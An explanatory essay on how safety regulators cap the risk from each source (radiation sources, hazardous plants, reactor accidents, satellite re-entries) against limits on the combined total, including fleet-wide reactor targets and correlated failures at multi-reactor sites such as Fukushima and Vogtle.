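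The cap on a single source, such as a nuclear plant or a hospital's X-ray equipment, is called a dose constraint. It applies to the dose that planners expect the source to give the people most exposed to it. The ICRP says the constraint must be lower than the dose limit but leaves the figure to national authorities, who consider the benefits of the source and how practical it is to reduce the dose. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, early proposals for revising the ICRP's advice put the figure for the public at 0.3 millisieverts a year. Someone exposed to three sources at that cap would receive 0.9 millisieverts a year, and a fourth would bring the total to 1.2.

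The ICRP introduced constraints to prevent unfairness, which is partly why it doesn't derive the constraint by dividing 1 millisievert by a number of sources. It mainly asks operators to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, given the costs. But an operator who looks only at the overall harm might choose a design that gives ten neighbours 0.8 millisieverts each and everyone else almost nothing. A constraint of 0.3 millisieverts would rule out that design even if the operator ran the only source in the country.

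The number of sources is also unknown. The ICRP's 2006 draft recommendations say that neither the operator nor the regulator has information about all the sources that contribute to a person's dose.

Finally, the ICRP assumes that most people near a source receive most of their regulated dose from that source. Suppose someone receives 0.3 millisieverts a year from a nearby plant and 0.01 from each of twenty distant sources. The total is 0.5, half the limit. If the limit were divided equally among the 21 sources, each would be allowed about 0.048 millisieverts, and the plant would have to cut its dose by more than five-sixths even though the person already had enough protection. But the assumption fails where four strong sources surround the same houses.

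Whether sources can be judged one at a time also depends on how their effects combine. The ICRP assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, so an extra 0.1 millisieverts adds the same risk however much a person receives from other sources. This holds if the total stays well below the doses that damage tissue directly.

The ICRP considered a much weaker cap before it settled on its final advice. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the ICRP was moving towards a constraint of 1 millisievert for the public, which would have let a single source use up all of the existing dose limit. In an early draft, the ICRP expected national authorities to choose values lower than its maximum, but "probably not by as much as a factor of ten".

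### The Dutch division by ten

The Dutch government chose a factor of ten. It published a general policy on environmental risk in 1989 and applied the same principles to radiation in 1990. It accepted a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 from all the radiation sources the policy covered, and divided it by ten to get 1 in a million for each source. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Principles of radiological protection* (1994) compares the radiation policy with the ICRP's system.

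To turn these risks into doses, the government assumed that 1,000 millisieverts raises a person's risk of fatal cancer by 2.5 percentage points. On that assumption, a risk of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to 0.4 millisieverts, and the cap for one source is 0.04 millisieverts. The ICRP's estimate of the cancer risk was twice as high, which would have halved both figures but kept the ratio between them at ten.

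The Health Council explains that the cap of 0.04 millisieverts a year on each source should guarantee that the sum stays within 0.4. This holds only if nobody receives the full 0.04 from more than ten sources. The government gave no priority to reducing doses below 0.0004 millisieverts a year, and it would take a thousand sources at that level to reach the 0.4 limit.

Unlike the ICRP's constraints, the Dutch cap was the same for every source. A source that exceeded it was unjustified, whatever its benefits. The Health Council thought the ICRP's approach left more room to weigh the health benefits of a lower dose against its cost. But a uniform cap gives an operator less to negotiate. In 1994, parts of the Dutch policy still needed changes in the law to take effect.

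In a 2004 decree, the Netherlands also applied the limit of 1 in a million to hazardous industrial sites. According to Duijm, the risk from an establishment must not exceed that level at homes, schools and hospitals. Existing establishments had until 2010 to comply, and until then they could expose such places to a risk of 1 in 100,000, the same as the radiation policy had allowed from all radiation sources combined. Duijm lists no higher limit for several establishments together.

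Judging each establishment separately has the same advantage and drawback as judging each reactor alone. The authority can decide on a permit from one company's data, but three establishments that each comply could together expose a house to up to three times the limit.

### Western Australia: two limits for industrial land

Western Australia set both a cap and a limit on the sum, but only for risk to industrial land. Under the Environmental Protection Authority's *Criteria for the assessment of risk from industry* (1992), the yearly risk of death from one plant should not exceed 50 in a million at its site boundary, and the combined risk that other plants impose on any industrial site should not exceed 100 in a million. The authority calls both figures targets.

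The limit on the total is only twice the cap on each plant, so two plants that each imposed the full 50 in a million on the same neighbour would reach it. More than two could operate nearby without exceeding the limit, because the cap applies at each plant's fence and the risk usually falls with distance. A plant at its cap might add only 10 in a million at a site several hundred metres away.

Housing has only a limit on the sum, set at 1 in a million. In an expanded discussion of *Criteria for the assessment of risk from industry* (1992), published three months later, the authority explains that it compares every limit except the 50 in a million with the combined risk from existing and proposed industry. A single plant could therefore use the whole limit for homes and leave none for the next company, even though the state had a cap that prevents this on industrial land.

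If the combined risk of existing plants and a proposed one exceeds a limit, the authority accepts no extra risk. As a rule of thumb, it expects a study of the cumulative risk where the sum is likely to come within about a factor of ten of a limit, which for homes would be roughly 0.1 in a million. The authority's *Preliminary interpretation of report by Technica Ltd*, on a proposed ammonia terminal, mentions an update to a cumulative risk model for Kwinana, an industrial area south of Perth, so someone had calculated the sum for at least that area.

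The calculation can still leave out small sources. The authority says most small facilities, such as gas tanks at petrol stations and chlorine stores at swimming pools, don't need their own risk assessment because ordinary regulations can control them. This saves a lot of work, and one such facility would rarely change the result. But a district with dozens of them could have a noticeably higher total risk than its cumulative study shows.

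### Capping each type of accident at Sizewell B

British regulators applied the method to a single reactor, treating each possible accident as a source. Their rules changed because of Sizewell B, a reactor the Central Electricity Generating Board planned to build on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who reported on the public inquiry into the project, found that the board and the nuclear regulator used different safety criteria, and he recommended removing the avoidable inconsistencies.

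In December 1988 the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate set both kinds of limit by amending its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Power Reactors* (1982). Any single accident that could cause a large uncontrolled release of radioactive material should happen less than once in 10 million reactor-years (10⁻⁷ per reactor-year). All such accidents together should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (10⁻⁶). The inspectorate said it made the change to recognise the assessment procedure that the inquiry had accepted for Sizewell B. Later editions have replaced these principles.

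If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the protection fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed, the frequency of that accident is 10⁻⁷ per year, which equals the cap.

The cap resembles the aviation limit for a single failure condition, but the inspectorate also limited the sum of the accident frequencies. Ten accidents at the cap would reach that limit. If a reactor has 200 possible accidents of this kind, their average frequency must be below 5 × 10⁻⁹, a twentieth of the cap. With that many accidents, the limit on the sum is much harder to meet than the cap, so the cap may seem unnecessary.

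Its main benefit is protection against a bad estimate. Suppose a design has a total of exactly 10⁻⁶, and one accident turns out to be ten times more frequent than the designer calculated. If that accident made up the whole total, the true figure is 10⁻⁵. If the cap had held it to 10⁻⁷, the true figure is only 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. More generally, if the sum is at its limit and the risk from one source at the cap is k times the estimate,

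true sum ÷ total limit = 1 + (k − 1) × cap ÷ total limit.

This doesn't help if the same mistake affects every estimate. The inspectorate also allowed assessors some judgement. If a design missed the figures, the assessor had to consider whether the designer had properly examined the possibility and cost of further reductions.

### How high should the cap be?

The four examples differ widely in how many sources can use their full cap without exceeding the total limit. The table also shows how many could stay within that limit if each used a fifth of its cap. The last column applies the formula above to a source whose risk is ten times the estimate.

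| Example | Cap on one source | Limit on the sum | Sources that fit at the full cap | Sources that fit at a fifth of the cap | True sum after a tenfold error, compared with the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public radiation dose, with the proposed 0.3 | 0.3 millisieverts a year | 1 millisievert a year | 3 | 16 | 3.7 times |
| Dutch radiation policy | 1 in a million a year | 10 in a million a year | 10 | 50 | 1.9 times |
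| Industrial land in Western Australia | 50 in a million a year | 100 in a million a year | 2 | 10 | 5.5 times |
| British reactor accidents | 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year | 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year | 10 | 50 | 1.9 times |

A low cap leaves room for more sources and limits the damage from one bad estimate, but it is expensive where there are few sources. Under the Dutch policy, someone who lives near a single radiation source could receive only 0.04 millisieverts from it, a tenth of what the government considered acceptable in total. The operator might have to spend heavily to reserve room that no other source would ever use. The Dutch cap is 7.5 times stricter than a constraint of 0.3 millisieverts, although the Dutch total is only 2.5 times stricter than the ICRP's.

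The best ratio therefore depends on how many strong sources can affect the same person. The ICRP's presumption of one dominant source supports a cap not far below the total, and the Dutch factor of ten makes more sense where many similar sources overlap. A regulator who doesn't know which situation applies could start with a low cap and raise it later, because lowering a cap is much harder once companies have built plants to meet it.

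### Splitting one plant into two

A cap on each source gives companies a reason to divide one large source into several smaller ones. Suppose a plant in Western Australia would create a risk of 80 in a million at its boundary, above the cap of 50. The owner transfers half the equipment to a sister company, and each half adds 40 in a million at the same place. Both companies then meet the cap and their combined risk is below the limit of 100, but the neighbours still face a risk of 80 in a million.

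A limit on the sum restricts how much a company can gain by splitting its plant. In Western Australia, splitting could at most double the risk that one owner's equipment imposes on a neighbour, from 50 to 100 in a million. With the Dutch ratio, it could increase the risk tenfold. In either case, the owner uses up part of the total that other companies might have needed. Without a limit on the sum, the owner could divide the plant and add equipment indefinitely.

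Measuring the risk at each site boundary makes splitting a site less attractive, because a new boundary then runs between the two halves. A tank that stood 100 metres from the old fence may be only 20 metres from the new one, where the risk it poses could be well above 50 in a million.

The ICRP's 2006 draft deals with the problem by defining a source as something for which protection can be optimised as a whole, such as all the radioactive releases from an installation. It warns against artificially subdividing a source to avoid protective action, and against grouping too many sources together to exaggerate the need for action. Two companies that release gas through the same filter would reasonably count as one source, since a better filter would reduce both releases.

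The definition gives less guidance when two companies have separate equipment on the same site. A regulator can then require a joint assessment, as New South Wales did at Botany Industrial Park, or give each company a lower cap. The ICRP's system allows lower caps because its constraints can vary, and the Dutch policy let authorities set stricter requirements in a licence.

For reactors, the effect of the cap depends on what counts as one accident. A designer could divide pipe breaks into large, medium and small ones and apply the 10⁻⁷ cap to each. This would weaken the protection against a single bad estimate, because one wrong assumption about pipes could affect all three. The sum wouldn't change, so the designer would still have to keep it below 10⁻⁶.

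### When nobody checks the sum

For the public, the ICRP's dose limit is mostly theoretical. The ICRP says it is rarely possible to assess a person's total exposure, and it wrote in a 2006 draft that the limit can't in principle be used to control operations. Regulators instead judge each source against its constraint. According to the Health Council, natural background radiation varies from place to place by about 1 millisievert a year, as much as the entire limit, so measuring the total dose outside a house wouldn't show whether the limit had been exceeded.

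If regulators enforce only the cap on each source, the permitted total grows with the number of sources, as it does when every reactor has its own limit. If twelve radiation sources each gave the same person 0.15 millisieverts, half of a 0.3 millisievert constraint, that person would receive 1.8 millisieverts even though every operator complied.

The main safeguard is the duty to reduce doses below the constraint wherever this is reasonable. The ICRP says that operators must not treat the constraint as a target. If doses average a fifth of the constraint, sixteen sources can expose the same person without the sum exceeding the limit. But how far operators must reduce doses depends on cost, so the duty doesn't guarantee any particular average.

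A stricter cap can also compensate for the lack of a limit on the sum. Duijm finds that Denmark's qualitative criteria are stricter than the numerical ones for any single event, but do not account for the several types of accident that often contribute to the total. He thinks the two effects may cancel out, but they would do so only by luck, because the number of accident types differs from plant to plant.

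Checking the sum is easiest when one organisation has all the figures. The designer of a reactor can add up the risks from its possible accidents in one model. The ICRP expects estimates of total dose to be more accurate for radiation workers than for the public, because employers can identify and control the sources their workers are exposed to on the job. In an industrial area, the figures are spread among many companies.

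An authority could also draw one contour around the whole industrial area, keep homes outside it and require the companies inside to keep their combined risk at the contour within 1 in a million. This would limit the combined risk to residents even if each permit still covered only one plant. The authority would have to recalculate the combined risk whenever a company expanded.

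## Limits set from the size of the fleet

A regulator can also start from the number of accidents that a whole country, or the whole world, should expect over some period, and work back to a limit for each unit:

limit per unit per year = acceptable number of accidents ÷ (number of units × years).

A thousand reactors, each with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year, would together have one core damage accident every ten years on average. If people will accept only one per century, each reactor's frequency must be no higher than 10⁻⁵ per year.

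| Reactors in the fleet | Average time between accidents if each is at 10⁻⁴ | Limit for each reactor to expect one accident a century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 years | 10⁻⁴ |
| 400 | 25 years | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 10⁻⁵ |
| 2,000 | 5 years | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

If the fleet grows during the period, the regulator has to add up the reactor-years. A fleet that grows steadily from 400 to 1,200 reactors over 50 years averages 800, which gives 40,000 reactor-years. A target of one accident over the 50 years then limits each reactor to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ accidents per year.

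If accidents are independent and average one a century, there is a 26 per cent chance of two or more in any given century. To have a 90 per cent chance of no accidents in a century, a regulator would have to limit each of 1,000 reactors to about 10⁻⁶ accidents a year.

### A thousand reactors that America didn't build

The regulatory staff of the US Atomic Energy Commission reasoned this way in a 1973 report known as WASH-1270. They were worried about reactors that fail to shut down. When a pump stops or a valve closes unexpectedly, control rods should move into the core and stop the chain reaction, which engineers call a scram. If the rods don't move, the core can melt. Ernst (1978), in *Draft Summary of ATWS Value-Impact Analyses*, a memorandum from inside the commission's successor, the NRC, set out the derivation:

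1. A serious accident should happen somewhere in the country no more than once in 1,000 years.
2. The country would eventually have 1,000 reactors, so each may have a serious accident no more than once in a million years (10⁻⁶ per reactor-year).
3. Failures to scram may use a tenth of that, or 10⁻⁷.

The staff combined a limit based on fleet size with a cap on one type of accident. British inspectors set the same two figures in 1988, after the Sizewell B inquiry.

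By 1978 the staff thought the country might have only about 500 reactors by 2000. The same arithmetic would then have given a yearly limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for each reactor, and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for failures to scram. But the staff relaxed the limit for failures to scram much further, to 10⁻⁶. Ernst's draft justified this without using the target of one accident in 1,000 years. It argued that planned improvements would keep accidents with radiation doses above the federal guidelines below 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. At that rate, on a very cautious estimate, 500 reactors would be slightly less dangerous to the public than aircraft crashes are to people on the ground. The draft allowed failures to scram a tenth of the 10⁻⁵, which gave the limit of 10⁻⁶.

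At those frequencies, 500 reactors would have a serious accident about once in 200 years, five times as often as the staff had intended in 1973. Failures to scram would by themselves cause one every 2,000 years, half the frequency originally allowed for all accidents. The staff were now setting the limit first and checking whether the resulting national total looked tolerable, rather than deriving the limit from an acceptable total.

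The final version, NRC's *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978), described the origin of the widely used one-in-a-million figure as unclear. It called the relaxed target an "aiming point". The staff estimated that potentially serious failures to scram would occur at existing reactors about twice in 10,000 reactor-years, which was 200 times as often as the new target allowed and 2,000 times as often as the old one. Manufacturers and plant owners considered such failures too unlikely to design for. According to NRC's *Item 9 ATWS (Former USI)*, the agency eventually settled the issue with a binding rule.

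WASH-1270 is probably the closest a regulator has come to a limit based on fleet size, and it was a staff position that the industry never fully carried out. The national limits in Gordon and colleagues' survey apply to each reactor or site and stay the same however many reactors a country builds.

The forecast behind WASH-1270 was also too high. It assumed about 1,000 reactors, but the United States had only about 100 in 2003. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* calculates that 100 reactors, each with a 10⁻⁷ chance per year, would have one such accident in 100,000 years. The 1973 staff had aimed for one in 10,000 years. If they had enforced their limit, owners would have paid for protection against the combined risk of 900 reactors that nobody built. If the forecast had been too low, the limit would have been too loose, and the regulator would have discovered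 this only after approving the extra reactors.

### One accident in fifty years

Thirty years later, MIT's *The Future of Nuclear Power* (2003) applied the method to the whole world. It examined what it would take for nuclear power to make a real difference to climate change. In its growth scenario, world capacity rises from the equivalent of 366 large reactors to at least 1,000 by 2050.

The researchers took a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year as the best estimate for American plants. At that rate, 40,000 reactor-years of operation between 2005 and 2055 would give an expected four accidents. They wanted one or fewer, so that nuclear power could triple in size without serious accidents becoming more frequent. They therefore recommended a frequency of 10⁻⁵, which designers of new reactors claimed they could already meet.

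A limit of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year is stricter than the target requires, since 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ would give exactly one expected accident. At 10⁻⁵ the expected number is 0.4 and the chance of at least one accident is about 33 per cent, compared with 98 per cent at the old frequency of 10⁻⁴. The stricter limit helps offset the higher risk from existing reactors. If the 366 existing reactors ran for another 20 years at 10⁻⁴, they would contribute about 0.7 expected accidents. New reactors at 10⁻⁵ would contribute 0.3 over the remaining reactor-years, bringing the total to just over one.

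Physics Today's *MIT Study Sees Nuclear Power as Green Weapon Against Global Warming* reported a slightly different target of less than one serious release of radioactivity in 50 years from the whole fuel cycle, which includes reactors and the plants that make fuel or reprocess it after use. MIT assumed that about one core damage accident in ten leads to a large early release, so reactors would cause only 0.04 such releases over the period, leaving almost the entire allowance for the other plants. The researchers thought that reprocessing plants had a much worse accident record than reactors and needed careful study, but did not assign these plants a share of the limit.

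Small reactors make the count harder to interpret, as they do at a single site. The researchers considered gas-cooled designs so small that about four would replace one large reactor. If these made up a third of the world's nuclear capacity in 2050, they would outnumber large reactors two to one, and the fleet would have about 2,000 reactors instead of 1,000. To keep the number of accidents the same, each reactor's limit would have to fall by half, even though the fleet produced no more electricity.

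A regulator could avoid this by limiting the fleet's total harm instead of the number of accidents. Under its new approach, the NRC measures harm to the public but still assesses each plant separately, so the national total would rise if companies built many small reactors.

### Rules that let the total grow

Aviation regulators fix an accident rate per flight hour and let the yearly total follow traffic. If traffic grows by 4 per cent a year, it doubles in about 18 years. The yearly number of accidents doubles too if the rate per hour stays the same. To keep that number level, the rate has to fall by almost 4 per cent a year. Airlines and manufacturers may well achieve this, but a fixed rate doesn't require it.

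The FAA's risk limits for rocket launches also apply to each launch. Until 2016, a company had to keep the expected number of public casualties below 30 per million launches for each of three hazards: falling debris, toxic gas and blast. The FAA replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 per launch, or 100 per million, for all three together. The old limits added up to 90 per million, so the permitted total barely changed, but one hazard could now account for most of it. The FAA wanted to be closer to the practice of the government's own launch ranges, and it considered the risk calculations too uncertain to justify a more precise figure. The rule doesn't limit the number of launches, so the total risk permitted in a year with 200 launches is ten times that in a year with 20.

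Satellites raise the same problem when they fall back to Earth. Since 2001, US government guidelines have set a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the risk that a re-entering object injures or kills someone on the ground. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American commercial satellites, applies this limit to each satellite. An operator that brought down 2,000 satellites a year, each with a risk right at the limit, would comply with the rule but cause one casualty every five years on average.

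The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), a report to Congress, estimated the total risk from twelve large satellite networks that companies had proposed by March 2021. If all twelve were running in 2035, about 28,000 dangerous fragments a year could survive re-entry. They would injure or kill 0.6 people a year on average, compared with 0.07 in 2021. The FAA put the yearly chance that debris would bring down an aircraft at 0.0007.

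More than 85 per cent of this risk came from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, assuming that pieces of its satellites reach the ground. In a letter quoted by KTVZ, an Oregon broadcaster, SpaceX called the claims "preposterous, unjustified, and inaccurate". The company said its satellites burn up completely, according to Geo News (2023). The FAA had acknowledged that the risk would hardly rise if this was true. Without Starlink's 85 per cent, the total for 2035 would be about 0.09 casualties a year, close to the 2021 level.

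The whole forecast therefore depends on one disputed input, and the number of injuries so far can't resolve the dispute. SpaceNews cites astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell's count of 358 Starlink satellites that had already come down. Even if each had carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing a casualty, the expected number of casualties would have been only 0.036. Searching for fragments that survived reentry would be more informative.

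Officials and companies have since recognised the problem of total risk, but have mostly not set a numerical limit. Under a 2019 update to the government guidelines, operators of large constellations should limit their cumulative risk, but the update gives no figure. The Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, recommends that operators calculate the yearly risk for their whole system. When the FCC asked for comments on a cumulative limit, companies with large constellations generally preferred to have each satellite judged alone, while others preferred a limit on the total. As of September 2023, the FCC had not set a cumulative limit.

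Adding up the risks would be fairly easy, because the FCC requires applicants to state the casualty risk as a number, according to the FAA's *Risks Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Large Constellations*. The FAA has proposed strict limits on uncontrolled re-entry by the upper stages of rockets, which are often heavier than the satellites they carry. Companies could instead steer a stage to a controlled re-entry or move it to a less crowded orbit. The proposal would reduce the total risk by making one kind of source safer, but it would not cap the total.

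### Should the limit tighten as the fleet grows?

MIT's researchers gave a reason for tightening the limit that depends on the total number of accidents rather than the rate per reactor. A serious accident anywhere damages public confidence, and governments may respond by closing other plants or banning new ones. Each new reactor therefore adds to a risk that the owners of all the others bear. If the number of reactors quadrupled and the rate per reactor stayed the same, accidents would be four times as frequent, and the risk to those owners would rise.

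But the benefits also grow with the fleet. Twice as many reactors produce twice as much electricity, so the number of accidents per unit of electricity stays the same. The MIT researchers estimated that 1,000 large reactors would avoid about 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon emissions a year if they replaced coal. If a tighter limit made some of those reactors too expensive, people might burn more coal instead. The limit would reduce nuclear accidents but could increase deaths overall, because pollution from coal plants kills people.

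A larger fleet also does not necessarily put any individual in more danger. Someone who lives beside one reactor is no less safe when another opens a thousand kilometres away. For satellites, 0.6 casualties a year among eight billion people gives each person an annual risk of about one in 13 billion. The FAA considers individual risk the better measure here because casualties are so rare. This seems reasonable for fragments that would usually hit one person at most, but it is less convincing for reactors, because one accident can displace whole towns and affect energy policy in other countries. A limit based on fleet size makes most sense where each accident does a lot of harm beyond its immediate victims.

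Some engineers expected safety to improve without a stricter limit. NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 a year for 100 reactors. It warned against multiplying the figure by 1,000 to predict the risk in 2000, because later reactors would be safer, as later cars and aircraft had been. Companies would then meet a tighter limit anyway, but if reactors didn't improve, the limit would be needed to keep the total down. MIT's best estimate for American plants in 2003 was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, twice the 1975 figure. The two estimates give no sign of the improvement that the 1975 study expected, although they don't show that reactors became more dangerous either, because the methods and plants differed.

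The main practical difficulty, as at a single site, is that existing units may use up the total before new ones arrive. Suppose a fleet has 400 old reactors, each with a 10⁻⁴ chance of an accident per year, and 600 new ones at 10⁻⁵. It would have an accident about every 22 years on average, and the old reactors would account for 87 per cent of the risk. Making the new reactors another ten times safer would lengthen the interval only to about 25 years. To reach one accident a century, the regulator would have to require owners to improve or close old reactors. Tightening the rules only for new reactors might even encourage owners to keep the old ones running longer.

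The regulator could instead set a strict limit from the start, based on the fleet it eventually expects. The first companies would then have to meet a stricter limit to leave room that later ones may never need, as they would have under WASH-1270. The regulator could also announce in advance that the limit will tighten when the fleet reaches certain sizes. Companies could plan for this, but the early limits would have to leave part of the total unused.

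A regulator that sets a yearly total also has to divide it among applicants. The FAA asks whether satellite operators should get shares in the order they apply, or whether all who apply in a given year should get equal shares. If the shares are equal, all applications must arrive at the start of the year. The regulator must also decide whether a satellite counts in the year it is launched or the year it re-enters, which may be hard to predict.

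A national regulator doesn't control a worldwide fleet. In MIT's scenario, the United States has 300 of the 1,000 large reactors. If the American reactors reached 10⁻⁵ and the rest stayed at 10⁻⁴, the world would have an accident about every 14 years instead of every ten. Similarly, the FAA has no authority over satellites that foreign companies launch from outside the United States. If an operator divided its launches between countries, the FAA might authorise only part of the constellation.

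## Whether shared causes and knock-on accidents spoil the sum

About 70 per cent of nuclear sites have two or more reactors, according to Cho, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-unit Level 2 probabilistic safety assessment*, but analysts have usually assessed those reactors one at a time. A regulator who adds up the separate results may get a misleading total for three reasons:

- A shared cause, such as a flood, can bring several accidents at once.
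- An accident at one source can set off an accident at another, or make it harder to prevent.
- Simultaneous accidents can do more harm than the same accidents would years apart, partly because they compete for the same crews and equipment.

### What happened between the reactors at Fukushima

All of this happened at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011. An earthquake cut off the site's outside power. The reactors that were running shut down safely and their emergency diesel generators started. Then a tsunami flooded the site and several reactors lost all power. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. Yang notes that Units 5 and 6 stood on higher ground and survived. The flood was therefore a shared cause for only part of the site.

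After that, what happened at one reactor depended on its neighbours. A hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 halted efforts to restore power at Unit 2. Hydrogen from Unit 3 reached Unit 4 and exploded there, although Unit 4's own core hadn't melted. Flying debris damaged portable equipment, and high radiation interrupted work outdoors (Higo and Miura, 2026, *Sequential Uncertainty Modeling for Unfolding Phenomena (SUM-UP) method*). The plant had emergency resources for an accident at one reactor (Samaddar, Hibino and Coman, 2014, *Technical Approach for Safety Assessment of Multi-Unit NPP Sites*), but several reactors needed them at once. Workers also had to protect the pools of used fuel.

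Before 2011, an analyst studying Unit 2 alone could have included a tsunami in the calculation, but would probably have left out an explosion next door that drove away the electricians. That omission would have made the risk estimate for Unit 2 too low.

Shared causes can also affect several sites at once. Yang counts fourteen reactors at four Japanese sites that faced similar challenges in 2011. In the North American blackout of 2003, thirty reactors in the United States and Canada either shut down automatically or had significant disturbances. A regulator who works from fleet size therefore can't assume that accidents at different sites are independent.

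### Two reactors that sometimes fail together

The NRC's study of two reactors at Vogtle gives a real example of partial dependence. Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, put the core damage frequency of one reactor at 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ a year and the frequency of accidents that damage both cores at 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Samaddar and colleagues give the formula for a site with two identical reactors:

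frequency of damage to at least one core = 2 × frequency for one reactor − frequency of damage to both.

The subtraction removes the double counting. The table compares the NRC estimate with the two extremes. Each reactor has the same core damage frequency in every row.

| Relation between the two reactors | Damage to at least one core | Damage to both cores in the same year |
| --- | --- | --- |
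| Fully independent | once in 4,000 years | once in 64 million years |
| NRC estimate | once in 4,200 years | once in 77,000 years |
| Every accident damages both | once in 8,000 years | once in 8,000 years |

Strong dependence between two sources halves the chance of at least one accident, but makes a double accident thousands of times more likely. At Vogtle, adding the two reactors' accident frequencies gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year for the site, about 5 per cent above the correct 2.37 × 10⁻⁴. But multiplying them, which assumes independence, would underestimate the frequency of double accidents by a factor of more than 800.

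Earthquakes cause 53 per cent of the double accidents in the NRC's estimate. Loss of the water that cools safety equipment causes 25 per cent, loss of outside power 14 per cent, wind 6 per cent and fire 2 per cent. In earthquakes with a peak ground acceleration between 0.7 and 0.9 times gravity, three-quarters of the accidents that damage one core also damage the other. In the strongest earthquakes, all of them do. For losses of outside power, the share is about 5 per cent or less.

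These results depend on assumptions about how likely failures at one reactor are to occur at the other too. If a defect disables several similar components at one reactor, the NRC staff usually assume a 20 per cent chance that it does the same at the other. For some very large groups of components, and for much of the earthquake damage, they assume that failure at one reactor always means failure at the other. They chose cautious general values because failures of this kind are too rare to measure well.

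An example from Samaddar and colleagues shows how little data may support such a value. Two reactors, each with two diesel generators, lose outside power. Ignoring repairs, both reactors lose all power about 2.4 times in a million years. About 95 per cent of this comes from shared defects that stop all four generators. The analysts assume that one in seven shared generator failures would stop all four, because only one of the seven events they used was of this kind. If they had classed two of the seven this way, their estimate for a double blackout would have nearly doubled.

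### Sites with six and ten reactors

Cho and colleagues modelled six identical Korean reactors running at full power and examined four causes that can affect the whole site. They assumed that a severe accident at one reactor has no physical effect on the others. For earthquakes, they set the correlation between reactors at 0.3, on a scale where 0 means the reactors respond independently and 1 means they respond identically. The table shows how many cores each cause damages when it damages at least one. The last column is calculated from their results.

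| Cause | One core | Two to five cores | All six cores | Average number of cores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of the final supply of cooling water | 98% | 2% | negligible | 1.02 |
| Loss of outside power | 92% | 8% | negligible | 1.09 |
| Earthquake | 49% | 41% | 11% | 2.4 |
| Tsunami | 42% | 3% | 56% | 3.9 |

Simple addition overstates the number of accidents by a factor equal to the average, because it counts a tsunami that damages six cores as six accidents. Across all tsunamis, the sum is 3.9 times the true frequency.

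Tsunami damage follows an all-or-nothing pattern because of the height of the site. A wave that stays below ground level almost always damages at most one core, but the model assumes that a higher wave floods all six reactors. Earthquakes damage more reactors as they get stronger. They also contribute far more to the total. In this model, one reactor's core damage frequency from earthquakes is about a hundred times that from tsunamis and nearly five times that from all failures that begin inside the plant.

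Accidents at several reactors make up an even larger share of those with a large early release. About 11 per cent of the earthquake accidents damage all six cores, but these account for about 43 per cent of the accidents with such a release. Accidents at a single reactor make up nearly half of the total but only 11 per cent of those with a large early release. One reason is that an earthquake strong enough to damage every core often also disables the valves that seal the containment buildings.

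The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and a higher value would mean more reactors damaged at once. The uneven shaking at Fukushima Daiichi is a reason not to set it too high. Peak east–west acceleration there ranged from 319 gal at Unit 4 to 550 gal at Unit 2 (a gal is one centimetre per second squared). A 2007 Japanese study that Yang cites found an average of 1.66 damaged cores per earthquake accident at an imaginary site with five reactors. This is well below the 2.4 for the Korean site, although the sites and methods differ.

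A newer Korean model shows how one such assumption can determine the main result. *Development of a Multi-Unit Tsunami PSA Model* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers ten reactors at the Hanul site, two of them still under construction. In the leading combination of failures, a tsunami cuts off the seawater supply and then disables outdoor water tanks, which damages four cores at once. The model treats identical tanks at eight reactors as a single item, so they all fail or none do.

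The study gives one type of outdoor tank a 27 per cent chance of failing in an 11-metre wave. With four such tanks, the choice of assumption has a large effect:

- If the tanks fail independently, there is a 72 per cent chance of losing at least one and a 0.5 per cent chance of losing all four.
- If they always fail together, both chances are 27 per cent.

The chance of losing all four tanks changes by a factor of about fifty, although each tank's strength stays the same. Cha and colleagues say the waves would probably affect some tanks more than others, and suggest assuming joint failure only for neighbouring pairs.

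These models may also miss some kinds of dependence. Yang describes a review of the incident reports that American plants sent to the NRC between 2000 and 2011. About 9 per cent of them, or 392 reports, may have involved a problem common to several reactors. Of these, 44 per cent concerned the organisation, 32 per cent shared connections, and only about 7 per cent events such as a loss of power that started trouble at several reactors. A mistake in a procedure, for example, can affect every reactor whose staff use it. Analysts have no agreed way to include organisational problems in their calculations, so even a detailed earthquake model may leave out a common source of trouble.

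### Accidents that spread to a neighbour

The NRC distinguishes two ways an accident can spread. In a cascading accident, trouble at one reactor damages that reactor's core and then another's. In a propagating accident, trouble at one reactor damages a neighbouring reactor's core but not its own. As with two adjacent chemical plants, only the propagating kind can make the simple sum underestimate the chance of at least one accident.

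Shared equipment can cause a similar error. At Hanul, Units 3 to 6 share one backup generator. Assessing each reactor separately could treat the generator as available to all four, even if they lost power together. Cha and colleagues avoid this by assigning the generator in their model to Unit 3 first, then to Units 4, 5 and 6 in that order. If Unit 3 needs it, the other three do without it.

Higo and Miura are developing a way to include effects that begin after a containment has failed, which ordinary assessments of one reactor leave out. They break each one down into a cause, a route and a consequence, such as a hydrogen explosion, flying debris and a broken water pipe next door. The calculation is then

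chance of the knock-on effect = chance of the cause × chance that the cause leads to the consequence.

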